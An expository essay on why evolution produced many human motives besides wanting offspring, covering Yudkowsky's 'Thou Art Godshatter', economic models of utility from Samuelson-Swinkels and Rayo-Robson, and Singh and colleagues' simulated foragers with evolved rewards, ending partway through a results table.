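# Direct and indirect motives for reproduction: how wanting children competes with sex, status and art

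## What the claim says and what counts as a direct motive

Natural selection favours heritable traits whose bearers leave more surviving offspring. It has shaped what animals want as well as how their bodies work. Most parents want their children to live, but people also want sex, food, sleep, the respect of their neighbours, answers to puzzles, and music. Biologists, psychologists, economists and philosophers have all asked how a process that favours only the copying of genes produced animals that spend so much time on other things.

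The claim has three parts. First, people have many motives, where a motive is a lasting disposition to seek a kind of thing or state, whatever the person believes about its effect on reproduction. Second, some motives are more direct than others, meaning that fewer causal steps separate satisfying them from having surviving descendants. Third, motives compete for limited time, money and attention, so a less direct motive can prevail over a more direct one. Hardly anyone disputes the first part. Ranking motives by directness takes some care, and how often the less direct ones prevail is an empirical question.

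The claim also appears in debates about artificial intelligence. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* summarises the argument that nobody should expect an AI system to adopt its training target by default, because humans evolved under pressure to maximise their genetic fitness and yet do not try to maximise it.

### Why a motive evolved and what the person wants

Selection tends to increase inclusive fitness, which is an organism's genetic success through its own reproduction and its effect on the reproduction of relatives. Relatives count because they carry copies of the same gene variants. A woman has an even chance of sharing any given variant with her full sister, so a trait that leaves her with one fewer child but helps her sister raise three more increases her inclusive fitness, since half of three is more than one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, points out in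 his essay *Thou Art Godshatter* that only variation within a breeding population matters here, so chimpanzees do not count as kin even though, by his figure, they share 95% of human genes.

Surviving descendants are, roughly, evolution's target outcome, meaning what a selecting or training process scores, and this is distinct from a person's motives. Suppose a child reaches for a ripe pear. Biologists call the evolutionary explanation the ultimate one, which is that humans have a taste for sweetness because ancestors who ate sugary food left more descendants. They call the explanation in terms of the child's own workings the proximate one, which is that the child wants the pear. Both can be true at once, and neither contains the other, so the child may have no interest in reproducing even though the taste evolved because it helped ancestors reproduce.

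Sweetness in this example is a proxy, something people want or find rewarding that tended to accompany the target outcome in past environments, whether or not it still does.

### How one selecting process could produce many motives

*Thou Art Godshatter* begins with an imaginary creature that cares only about inclusive fitness and works out everything else it should do from that goal. It would eat because it believed that food was necessary for reproduction, have sex only to conceive, and give up sweets once they became harmful. Its other desires would all be instrumental, meaning that it held them because it believed that satisfying them would bring about something else it wanted. Some people object that a creature with no separate drive to eat would starve. Yudkowsky answers that it would eat if it wanted to reproduce and knew that starving would prevent that. He says the same of curiosity,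 arguing that the creature will pursue open-ended inquiry if it knows that doing so helps it reproduce.

Such a creature is possible in principle, so the essay has to explain why humans are not like it. Much of the explanation is historical. Brains that learned from reward existed for millions of years before brains that could reason across many subjects. No early animal could work out that sugar eaten in autumn becomes stored fat, which keeps it alive through winter so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer. It didn't need to, because an apple tastes good, and that reward comes moments after the behaviour. When human reasoning appeared, people used it to get more of the rewards they already had, which was a far smaller change than rebuilding the whole motivational system around fitness.

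An early human who tried to maximise inclusive fitness would also have done it badly for lack of knowledge. Nobody had a concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and biologists took even longer to understand causes of reproductive success such as costly signalling, in which a display is convincing because it takes a lot of effort or resources.

Evolution instead produced what the essay calls "a thousand shards of desire", which people pursue whether or not doing so adds descendants, through pleasures such as sex with birth control, chocolate and Bach on a CD. The essay offers an argument and familiar examples, but no data. Contraception is the strongest example because it prevents pregnancy while leaving most other consequences of sex in place, and someone who wanted sex only as a means to children would have no use for it. The Bach example is weaker. Yudkowsky counts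 it among pleasures that match ancient reinforcers, which assumes that something in music was once associated with reproductive success, a hypothesis that needs its own support.

### Directness as a matter of degree

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues came to the idea of a scale from computer science. They concluded, with support from simulated foragers, that no sharp line separates extrinsic motivation, where an animal acts for a particular rewarding consequence such as food, from intrinsic motivation, where it plays or explores for the sake of the activity. Rewarding activities lie along a continuum according to how directly they bear on evolutionary success, with having sex nearer the direct end than childhood play.

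Their discussion adds the qualification that sex and play are both only predictors of evolutionary success. No human motive is therefore completely direct, and calling a motive "direct" always means that it is more direct than some other motive.

The number of steps also depends on how finely one divides the chain, so the order of motives means more than any count. Nor is directness the same as reliability. Sex is only a few steps from a surviving child, yet most single acts of sex lead to no conception, while eating is many steps away and nothing else happens without it. A change of surroundings can alter the distance as well, as contraception does when it makes conception depend on a further decision. (The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson use "direct" differently, for a property of the mechanism that produces a behaviour.)

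### The wish for grandchildren

The clearest statement that distant motives win comes from an internet forum comment on *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, a post about training AI systems on human ratings of their answers (RLHF). The post's author had argued that early humans knew nothing of inclusive fitness, so evolution had no "knob" on the genome to turn up a wish for it. The commenter objected that early humans could count their children and grandchildren and compare the total with their peers', and that this number is a very good proxy for fitness. The post's author partly agreed and suggested that evolution had, to some degree, given people a desire for surviving grandchildren.

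The commenter answered "Basically no", based on introspection. Picturing a couple of grandchildren felt nicer than picturing none, but picturing a hundred felt worse. A desire to read books influenced the commenter's daily behavior far more than any thought of descendants. The commenter reported some motives that concern children, such as pleasure in watching a child get past a confusion and in being loved by people in one's care, but said that motives of comfort, challenge, competition, curiosity and status "almost always swamp" these. The commenter claimed that replacing all these motives with a counter of grandchildren would give the same person higher fitness, especially today but probably in the ancestral environment too.

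If the wish would have been so useful, why did evolution not strengthen it? The commenter made four guesses:

- Thinking has a cost. Time spent working out that good friendships in the tribe raise the expected number of grandchildren may not have repaid an ancestral human.
- Early humans may not have been intelligent enough for planning over that length of time.
- Evolution adapts machinery that already exists and often gets stuck with an inferior design as a result.
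- Genes affect goals by a complicated route, so some changes of goal may be impossible, or very unlikely to arise from small genetic changes.

These guesses do not all fit the claim they are meant to explain. If planning for grandchildren took too much time or was too hard, a wish for grandchildren would have done little for an ancestral human, and its absence needs no further explanation. Only the guesses about inherited machinery and about the route from genes to goals allow that the wish would have been useful and still failed to evolve. The guess about inherited machinery is also Yudkowsky's main reason. In reply, the post's author counted limits of time and intelligence as cases where people did not carry out their plans or the plans did not succeed. He also conceded that his theory fits the facts but may not explain them better than its rivals do.

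The premise about counting has some support. Scientific American reports that fish, bees and newborn chicks can recognise quantities of up to four at once, and that some animals can tell two large quantities apart if the difference is big enough. To count grandchildren, though, an animal must also know whose offspring are whose.

The comment is only one person's report, so it is limited evidence about human motives in general. It also confuses two meanings of priority. A motive can have priority because it takes up most of a person's day, or because it prevails when two motives conflict. A father may spend ten times as many hours on novels as on thinking about his daughter and still drop the novel the moment she screams. And a person who wants two grandchildren rather than a hundred still wants grandchildren; the wish has a limit, as hunger does. The comment makes a fair case that such wishes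 take up little of an ordinary day, but it doesn't establish which motive gives way in a conflict.

### What "derived" can mean

Writers often call the love of status or music a derived goal, but that term covers three different things. A primary reward is rewarding because of how the organism is built, not because the organism has learned that it signals another reward. It can still be only distantly connected to reproduction, as exploration is. A secondary reward becomes rewarding during an organism's lifetime because it predicts a primary one, as the rattle of a food tin predicts food for a cat. A by-product is a trait that selection did not itself favour but that exists as a side effect of other traits.

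Psychologists once hoped to explain nearly all motivation through learning. Clark Hull, in books published between 1943 and 1952, argued that behaviour comes from a few primary drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, or from learned wants for things that had accompanied the relief of those drives. On that view, a monkey explores because exploring once led to food. Singh and colleagues recount the evidence that led most psychologists to abandon this theory. Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles for no external reward, and hungry rats, under certain conditions, explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating.

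Two findings were decisive in showing that exploration is a primary reward rather than a learned one. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring brings food or comfort. Exploration also stays rewarding without being paired with either, whereas a rat that has learned to find a tone rewarding because it comes before meals loses interest once the meals stop following. We can therefore distinguish a learned reward from a primary one by breaking the connection between the thing and whatever it predicts, and seeing whether the wanting fades.

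Habits complicate the test. Someone who took up running to lose weight may still run every morning ten years after losing it, either out of habit or because running now brings other rewards, such as company or a clear head. Persistence is therefore strongest as evidence of a direct motive when it lasts a long time, when no other reward has replaced the original one, and when the motive appeared too early in life to have been learned.

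A learned reward fades, a process called extinction, when it stops predicting another reward. Contraception breaks the connection between sex and descendants but leaves the pleasure intact. That people still have sex when using it shows that they do not want sex merely as a means to children, but not that sex is a primary reward, because a learned reward would also persist as long as the pleasure it predicted kept arriving.

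The test also cannot identify a by-product. If music pleases people only because their hearing and emotions happen to respond to it, the pleasure still comes from how they are built, and it will persist just as a reward favoured by natural selection would. "Primary" describes how a reward works in the living animal, so deciding whether the reward is a by-product requires separate evidence about how it arose in the past.

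### Score, reward and want

Singh and colleagues distinguish mathematically between three roles a target can play. A fitness function *F* assigns a single number, *F*(*h*), to the complete history *h* of a life. A reward function assigns numbers to events as they happen during that life. A value function, which the agent learns from experience, estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and the agent steers towards situations with high estimates. Selection adjusts the reward function to what holds across many environments, while learning adjusts the value function to the one environment in which the agent lives. For example, sweet fruit is worth having nearly everywhere, so selection can make it rewarding, but each animal has to learn which trees bear it.

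Suppose *F*(*h*) is the number of children an agent produces. A reward function could give one unit of reward at each birth and none at any other time. This is a fitness-only reward, meaning one given solely for events that raise the score on which the agent is selected. Even here the three roles stay distinct, because the agent might learn which situations lead to reward without having any concept of a child.

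People can want things that will never trigger a reward signal. A dying woman may want her grandchildren to prosper after her death, when she can no longer take pleasure in it. This makes the argument about grandchildren hard to settle. Having grandchildren is close to what natural selection favors, and people can picture them, but neither fact guarantees that picturing them moves anyone to act.

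The table orders five motives by how many steps remain between satisfying the motive and having descendants. The entries for status and art are the least certain, because how they lead to descendants is disputed.

| Motive | Causal steps to surviving descendants | What happens when the link is cut |
|---|---|---|
| Care for a child | One: the child, kept safe, grows up | Adoptive parents care for children who carry none of their genes |
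| Wish for a child | Two: somebody cares for the child, and it grows up | Many people who cannot conceive go on wanting a child, and some adopt |
| Sex | Four: conception, birth, care, survival | People go on having sex with contraception |
| Status | Five or more by way of a mate; fewer where rank helps to feed children already born | People can go on seeking it where it brings no extra children |
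| Art | Unknown: perhaps by way of courtship or status, perhaps no route at all if art is a by-product | People listen to recorded music alone |

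## Why people want food and not only offspring: the economists' models

Yudkowsky's imaginary creature eats only to reproduce, but people also enjoy food for its own sake. Economists use "utility" to mean whatever a person's choices maximise. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why utility is not simply offspring, with food valued only as a means. They add that people today readily give up expected offspring for other goods, and point to the fall in birth rates as incomes rose.

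In the economists' models, people want food and not only offspring because individuals lack information, a point Yudkowsky also made informally. The models show when this ignorance makes a separate pleasure in eating useful, and how strong that pleasure should be.

### A single choice between eating and refusing

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, imagine an animal that makes one decision: whether to eat some food. Afterwards it either survives long enough to reproduce (a success) or doesn't. *D* is the true difference that eating makes to its chance of success. If eating raises that chance from 50% to 60%, *D* is 0.10. If a rival guards the food, *D* may be negative.

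The animal cannot observe *D*, but it sees signs of how risky it is to eat and how risky it is to go without. It turns each sign into an estimated chance of success and subtracts one from the other to get *d*, its estimate of *D*. Success has a utility of 1 for the animal, and eating may also bring a pleasure *u*, whatever happens next. A pleasure of 0.12 is worth as much as a rise of 12 percentage points in the chance of success.

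The animal eats when *u* + *d* is above zero. If the aim is to reproduce, it should eat when *D* is above zero. When *u* is zero, its desire to eat is purely instrumental.

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that if this animal processes its information flawlessly, it does strictly better wanting only descendants than also wanting food. Any added pleasure would make it eat in some cases where its own correct estimate was against eating. It would still make mistakes because its information is incomplete, but no change of taste could reduce them. They also prove that if the animal misreads its information, some nonzero *u* generally does better than zero. Zero remains best only if the animal's errors happen to cancel out in the cases where it is undecided, and almost any small change in the environment would upset that balance.

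### How strong the pleasure should be

A slightly stronger pleasure makes no difference to an animal that was going to eat anyway, or to one that was far from eating. It matters only when the animal is close to indifferent, which happens when *d* is about equal to −*u*. If eating is a good idea on average in those cases, a larger *u* would raise the animal's chance of success, and if it is a bad idea, a smaller *u* would. The best *u* therefore satisfies

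E[*D* | *d* = −*u*] = 0,

which means that the true gain from eating averages zero over all the occasions when the animal's estimate is −*u*.

Suppose that E[*D* | *d*] = 0.06 + 0.5*d*. When the animal thinks that eating makes no difference, eating adds 6 percentage points to its chance of success on average. The expression equals zero when *d* is −0.12, so the best level of pleasure, *u*, is 0.12. Without the pleasure, the animal would refuse food when its estimate was −0.05, which would lower its chance of success by 3.5 percentage points on average.

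The best *u* corrects the animal's error at the point of indifference, not its average error. Suppose *d* averages 0.40 in this example. The true gain then averages 0.26, so the animal usually overrates eating, and correcting its average error would require a mild distaste for food. The best *u* is still 0.12, because the animal underrates eating at the point of indifference.

An animal with poorer information needs a stronger pleasure in eating. If the 0.5 in the formula falls to 0.1, meaning the estimates are less reliable, the best *u* rises to 0.6. If the number falls to 0.06, the best *u* is 1, and the animal eats regardless of what it believes. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that blinking is close to this extreme. People can put it off for only a few seconds, presumably because they are unlikely ever to have reliable information that blinking is a bad idea.

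Suppose the environment changes, perhaps because food has become plentiful, so that E[*D* | *d*] = −0.04 + 0.5*d*, while *u* stays at 0.12. Eating is now worthwhile only when *d* is above 0.08, but the animal still eats whenever *d* is above −0.12. Between those values it eats at an expected loss, which reaches 10 percentage points at the lower end. The inherited pleasure causes only the mistakes between −0.12 and 0. Between 0 and 0.08 the animal would eat even if it took no pleasure in food, because it overrates the benefit. The best *u* in the new environment would be −0.08, a slight distaste.

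### The value an animal already sees

Since *u* makes up for errors, it should cover only the part of an action's value that the animal fails to see. Even a vital action needs no pleasure of its own if the animal understands what it is for. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of someone who likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it, and so does not need a separate taste for courtship. They infer from the pleasure of sex that people are better at working out how to get sex than at calculating its benefits.

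This gives a reason why indirect motives exist and suggests roughly where to expect them. Pleasure is useful at the point in the causal chain where the animal's understanding ends. The animal can treat the earlier steps as means of reaching that point, and it need not think about the later ones.

The same logic applies to fear, where the size of a danger matters less than whether people can learn about it safely. Samuelson and Swinkels ask why so many people fear snakes and so few fear mushrooms. Suppose that one in a thousand crossings of a snake-infested swamp ends in a fatal bite and the traveller notices nothing on the others, while a poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in a thousand and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but most people who eat one survive and learn to avoid it. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no such warning, and after about 700 crossings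 has an even chance of being dead. A fear of snakes that persists even when a person hears that the swamp is safe can therefore protect them. The figures are invented, and the argument shows only that such a fear could have been useful.

### Temptation without a change of environment

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that people would struggle with temptation even in the environment where their tastes evolved. People often explain overeating differently, by saying that tastes evolved when food was scarce and food is now plentiful. The changed environment in the worked example fits that explanation.

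Their argument starts from the fact that an animal's judgments are more reliable in some settings than in others. Migration routes and hunting conditions change quickly, and a hunter can observe the changes, so if he thinks today's hunt is a bad idea, he is probably right. But several years of plenty reveal little about whether there will be a famine next year, so he is less reliable when he thinks he can safely leave the steak in front of him. His pleasure in steak is fixed and has to serve in both settings. If it is strong enough to make him eat meat that he would wrongly pass up, it also sends him on hunts that he rightly thinks too dangerous.

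A penalty for refusing food that is present solves this problem. In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's numerical examples, the best push towards eating is 0.375 when food is at hand and 0.125 when it is not. Both values result if eating always brings a pleasure of 0.125 and leaving available food uneaten brings a displeasure of 0.25. Because the displeasure arises only when food is present, a diner who orders steak may wish that he had never entered the restaurant. Similarly, a person may prefer to keep cashews out of sight but, once they are on the table, would rather eat them than look at them. A dieter may even avoid a temptation that she is certain to resist, because resisting is unpleasant.

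Inner conflict is therefore weak evidence that a proxy no longer tracks the target outcome, because the conflict could have been just as sharp in an environment where the taste benefited those who had it.

### Offspring plus a term for the action

Samuelson and Swinkels model an animal that makes poor use of the information it has, whereas Rayo and Robson model an individual who reasons correctly from incomplete information. One part of the information, *s*, concerns what has stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food as a source of energy. The other, *t*, concerns local conditions, such as where the prey is, how strong it looks and what else there is to eat. In their principal-agent problem, Nature is the principal, which observes *s* and designs a utility function, and the individual is the agent, who observes *t* and acts. The principal is a metaphor for the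 long-run result of trial and error among people with different heritable tastes.

Here *n* is the number of offspring, *a* is the amount eaten and *u*(*a*) is the utility attached to eating itself. (Samuelson and Swinkels use *y* for the pleasure of eating, while Rayo and Robson use it for offspring.) The best utility function depends on whether the individual knows *s* and whether utility can vary with *t*.

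| | Utility can vary with local information | Utility cannot vary with local information |
|---|---|---|
| The individual knows *s* | Either *n* alone or a fixed response to each circumstance | *n* alone |
| The individual does not know *s* | A fixed response to each circumstance: 1 for the right act, 0 for any other | *n* + *u*(*a*) |

Rayo and Robson think the last case is the closest to humans. Nobody is born knowing that the match between her immune system and her mate's affects their children's health, although compatible mates do appear to smell better to her. People also constantly draw inferences and change their behaviour accordingly, rather than following an immense list of instructions like automatons.

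Their main theorem is that in this last case an individual with utility *n* + *u*(*a*), with *s* built into the shape of *u*, makes the choice that would be best for someone who had both kinds of information. An individual with utility *n* alone almost never does. The theorem assumes that the right amount to eat rises steadily with *t*, so each amount is right for exactly one local reading. One can then set the slope of *u* at each amount to exactly offset the effect that a person with that reading expects another mouthful to have on her offspring, so that she stops there.

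This numerical example follows the simplest case in their paper. Suppose there is a right amount to eat each day, and expected offspring fall with the square of the distance from it. Ancestral experience suggests 10 units, this season's local signs suggest 6, and the ancestral evidence is three times as precise. Someone with both pieces of evidence would weight them three to one and eat 9. An individual who wants only offspring, and has only the local signs, eats 6. If she also likes meals close to 10 units, with *u*(*a*) = −3(*a* − 10)², where 3 is the ratio of precisions, she eats 9, because at that point another small bite would raise *u* exactly as fast as it lowered the offspring she expects.

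By her own estimate, she is giving up offspring for food when she eats 9 instead of 6. In the ancestral environment, her estimate is less accurate than the ancestral evidence, and eating 9 is the better choice for her descendants. She actually gives up offspring only if the ancestral evidence goes out of date, so that 6 is now right and she still eats 9. Rayo and Robson warn that the arrangement may no longer serve reproduction in modern conditions, above all because of contraception.

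The weight on *u* depends on how precise the ancestral information is compared with the individual's own. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, where the two main dangers are polar bears and rivers. Hikers worry more about bears, although they cross so many rivers that rivers are the greater danger overall. Ancestral experience is enough to decide whether to approach a bear, because there are few good reasons to walk up to a large carnivore. But hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether a crossing is safe depends on conditions only they can see. This example is an anecdote, and nobody has yet used the model to predict the strength of a fear before measuring it.

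Rayo and Robson issued their 2012 draft as a working paper of Yale University's Cowles Foundation in 2013 and revised it in April 2014. IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists no journal version. Rayo and Robson state their conclusion more sharply in the revised abstract: people's degree of ignorance about what an outcome is worth determines how strongly they want it. They also reject as inaccurate the common view that people want things in proportion to how much those things contribute to fitness.

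### Too few births to learn from

An animal that could not reason about the consequences of food might still learn them by trying one diet, seeing how many young it had, then trying another and keeping the better one. Robson (2001) explains in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that this works badly because each individual has too few offspring to show reliably which diet is better.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a small example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these probabilities. An individual with no prior preference tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more offspring, and tosses a coin if they tie. Such an individual commits to B, the worse option, one time in three. Individuals born with a preference for A always choose it and have 5/3 offspring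 on average, compared with 4/3 from B. If one counts only offspring from the option each individual commits to, the line with the inborn preference grows about 7% faster per generation than the line that experiments, and is about twice as large after ten generations.

The inborn preference for a food draws on the experience of a great many ancestors, but the individual still has to learn where to find it. Robson (2001) gives a more formal treatment in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, where individuals must choose repeatedly between gambles with unknown odds. If their utility reflects the rate at which each outcome produces expected offspring, a simple rule of thumb lets them adapt quickly to any odds. Conversely, anyone whose rule succeeds whatever the odds must choose as though guided by that same utility function.

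Robson compares utility to the scores in a chess program. The program can search only a few moves ahead, so its designers have it score the pieces and position it would reach, using values they could estimate from many complete games. Capturing a rook is a good enough sign of winning to guide play. Utility also requires less information than a list of instructions. An animal that might face any pair from a hundred foods would need 4,950 instructions, one for each pair, or just a hundred values to compare.

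Robson's argument needs less reasoning from the animal than the other two models do, and it applies to any agent that learns from rare events. Simulated foragers show the same effect. The argument can also produce a creature that wants food but has no wish for offspring, whereas the other two models explain why people want both. Samuelson and Swinkels's animal always wants success itself, and Rayo and Robson's individual still puts weight on offspring unless the ancestral information is infinitely more precise than her own.

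### How well the assumptions hold up

All of these models assume that selection produces the best available utility function. Samuelson and Swinkels defend this assumption for their own model by arguing that small changes are enough. If a slightly stronger liking for steak helps, mutations can supply it, and a series of such improvements leads to the best strength of liking. This argument requires that the best taste for one animal not depend on the tastes of others, which is more plausible for food than for rank.

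A harder problem is that history alone could produce the same tastes. If animals enjoyed food long before they could reason about offspring, as Yudkowsky argues, people might have inherited the enjoyment whether or not it still corrected any errors. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude from the range of things people enjoy that people must process information imperfectly. That follows only if selection has had enough time and variation to remove pleasures that no longer help. Evidence that pleasures and fears are strongest where people's own judgement is poorest would favour their account, but so far only illustrations such as snakes, mushrooms and bears support that claim.

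The most important assumption in Samuelson and Swinkels's model is that the animal must use one rule to turn every sign into an estimate, however reliable the sign. Without this assumption, the animal could want only success and reason correctly about each case. They admit that a single rule is unrealistic but argue that any feasible set of rules would be coarse compared with the variety of situations an animal meets. Selection can easily adjust how much people like carrots, but building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would be far harder. They observe that a basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, whereas a summary of even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would take thousands.

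A better rule would not solve the problem either. In one of their examples, the chance of success from eating varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the animal sees it exactly. The chance from refusing is always 1/3, but the animal's sign of it is pure noise. If the animal takes both signs at face value, the best *u* is 1/3. An animal without the pleasure then has a 50% chance of success and an animal with it has 52.5%, compared with 55.6% for one that knew both chances. Some other rule would make zero the best *u* when the chance from refusing is 1/3, but it would fail when that chance was different.

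Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that utility makes up for the difference between what an agent predicts and what is true, but object that the economists treat the size of a pleasure as unrelated to the value of the action. They argue that pleasures probably evolved before prediction, and that an animal guided by pleasure alone would have died out unless it enjoyed what was good for it. This criticism fails against Samuelson and Swinkels, because in their linear example a more valuable action tends to have a larger *u*. It is a stronger objection to Rayo and Robson's statement that ignorance determines what people want.

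Korb and Brumley also ran simulations in which asexual agents on a grid chose repeatedly between two actions. When the agents at first underrated one of the actions, its average utility reached 0.84 if utility began to evolve before prediction, and 0.40 if prediction began first. But the true chances of success stayed fixed throughout each run. Samuelson and Swinkels set this case aside as trivial, because any large enough reward for the better action will do. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about how strong a pleasure should be when circumstances vary.

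They also object that the economists count an individual's own offspring rather than inclusive fitness, and that the animal in the model has no memory. The same reasoning would apply with inclusive fitness as the score, and effects on relatives are probably even harder for an animal to see. The lack of memory is a real limitation, because an animal that remembered its mistakes could correct some of them, though memory helps little with a famine that comes once in several generations.

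A modern person can know far more about food than any ancestor did. Suppose she learns enough that her estimates are right on average, so that E[*D* | *d*] = *d*. The best *u* for her is now zero, because her estimates no longer contain the error that *u* corrected. But learning changes *d*, not *u*, so she still has the 0.12 she was born with, and she eats at an expected loss whenever *d* lies between −0.12 and 0.

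Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that people treat their tastes as evidence and ask how much weight each deserves. A pregnant woman who craves a food without knowing why has some reason to think the food is good for the fetus. Someone who faces no risk of famine should give little weight to an urge to put on 20 pounds before winter. The animal in their model could not follow this advice, because it ignores its own pleasures when making its estimates.

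The advice also assumes that she wants what the taste evolved to promote. Samuelson and Swinkels acknowledge that people can understand why they have a taste and still disagree that its evolutionary result is desirable. A woman who wants no children can still enjoy food, even though she has no use for *u* as a guide to reproduction.

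## Simulated foragers rewarded only for fitness, and foragers given other rewards

The economists' models concern an animal that already has estimates and must choose. An animal that starts life ignorant must also learn, and what it finds rewarding affects what it tries and therefore what it learns. Computer scientists at the University of Michigan and the University of Massachusetts studied this effect with simulated foragers that were identical except for their rewards. They scored each forager on how much it ate and compared the scores.

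### How the foragers learn

The foragers use reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each time step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a number as its reward and moves to a new state. In the two earliest experiments the agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each step it moves that estimate part of the way towards

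*r* + 0.99 × (the highest *Q* available in the new state),

where *r* is the reward it has just received. The 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 90% of its full size. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one.

Under this rule, value spreads backwards slowly. When a forager first eats, only its estimate for eating in that place goes up. The step that leads to the food gains value on the next visit, and the step before that on a later visit.

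### The best reward for a particular learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the optimal reward function as the one that produces the highest expected fitness once the agent has learned from it. In symbols,

*r*\* = the *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)],

where *F*(*h*) is again the fitness score of a whole life, lived here with reward function *r* in an environment drawn at random from some set. The best reward therefore depends on the set of environments, on how the agent learns and on how long it lives.

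By definition, the optimal reward does at least as well as a fitness-only reward, because the fitness-only reward is one of the candidates. The useful results of the simulations are therefore the size of the gap and the kind of reward that does best.

### Food and water

The first world is a 6-by-6 grid, and walls with gaps in them divide it into four rooms. One corner has food that never runs out and another has water. Their positions change only between lives. The forager can move in four directions, eat and drink. Eating stops its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty forager cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so it takes about ten steps on average to return.

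Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on whether the forager was hungry and whether it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 ways of assigning values between −1 and 1 to the four combinations, in lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best assignment was this:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A fitness-only reward has to give the same value whether or not the forager is thirsty, because thirst is not counted in the fitness score. Many rewards that varied with thirst beat the best fitness-only reward throughout the forager's life.

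The penalty for thirst is 0.04, the difference between the two values for a hungry forager. The researchers ignored the bottom row because the forager is rarely free of hunger. Every reward that beat the best fitness-only reward included a positive thirst penalty. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only penalties close to that value did better than no penalty.

A larger penalty for thirst made foragers drink more and eat less. Suppose, using invented figures, that a round trip between water and food takes 30 steps, and the forager is thirsty for 15 of them and eats five times. With a penalty of 0.04 per thirsty step, thirst subtracts 0.6 from its reward on each trip, and the meals add about 2.5. With a penalty of 0.4, thirst subtracts 6, and the forager collects more reward by staying at the water and drinking. In the experiment, some foragers avoided thirst far more than the best one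 did and had low fitness because they ate too seldom.

The simplest fitness-only reward, which is positive when the forager is fed and zero otherwise, did very poorly. A version that also imposed a small penalty on every hungry step did better, although both versions reward being fed more than being hungry. Singh and colleagues presume that the difference arises early in learning, when all estimates are close to zero. With the penalty, the estimates for actions the forager has tried fall below zero, so untried actions look better and it tries them. Without the penalty, the estimates stay near zero, and the forager depends largely on chance to reach the food when it isn't thirsty. This weakness comes from the learner's starting point, not from fitness as a goal, so the version with the penalty is the fairer comparison. Foragers given that version still did worse than foragers given other rewards.

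Evolution cannot list every possible reward and test each one. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) repeated the experiment with genetic programming, a search that repeatedly varies small computer programs and keeps the more successful ones. The rewards it found beat the best of the original 3,240 because the search was not confined to a preset list of values. Adding irrelevant random numbers to the information a reward could use slowed the search only a little. These were early results from one small world, but they show that variation and selection can find such rewards.

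### Boxes that stay empty for half a life

In the second experiment, the food is inside two boxes in two corners of the same grid. When the forager opens a box, the box is half-open for one step, and the forager must eat the prey in that step, before it escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. In one version, closed boxes contain food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first half.

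The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions based on hunger and the state of the boxes. In 2010 Singh and colleagues published the best values for both versions:

| State of the forager | Food all life: best reward | Food all life: best fitness-only | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best fitness-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
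| Fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | 0.1 or 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 to −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When the boxes start out empty, the forager with the best reward opens them anyway, because a half-open box raises its reward from −0.05 to −0.01. By the time food appears, it has learned the way to both boxes, and it eats at a nearly steady rate from then on. The fitness-only forager learns that opening boxes leads to food only after the food arrives, so its rate of eating climbs gradually.

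The forager with the best reward settles into running back and forth and eating from both boxes, whereas the fitness-only forager mostly waits beside one box for it to close. Running works better because the researchers set the boxes to close so slowly that walking to the other one is usually quicker than waiting. Here too, a reward can be too strong. With some rewards, the foragers kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less, because they did not stop to take the food.

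Singh and colleagues explain that the forager would probably not learn the same behavior if it were instead given a high initial estimate for opening boxes, which amounts to an inborn expectation that opening boxes is worthwhile. The forager revises its initial estimate as it learns, so it could unlearn this expectation over 10,000 steps of empty boxes, before the expectation became useful. A built-in reward for opening boxes doesn't depend on finding food, so experience of empty boxes cannot remove it.

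### A reward for novelty

The 2010 paper adds a forager with a different weakness. It lives in a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors, and a worm lies at the end of one of them. The forager cannot see the worm until it gets there. When the forager eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.

This forager builds a model of the world by counting what has followed each action, then plans as well as the model allows. The model includes where the forager is, whether it is hungry and whether a worm is present, but not where it has already looked. So the model predicts food where the forager found it before, although a new worm never appears where the forager ate the last one.

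Singh and colleagues let the reward combine eating with novelty. They measured novelty as 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the forager last took the same action in the same state. Over lives of 10,000 steps, the foragers ate the following numbers of worms on average:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
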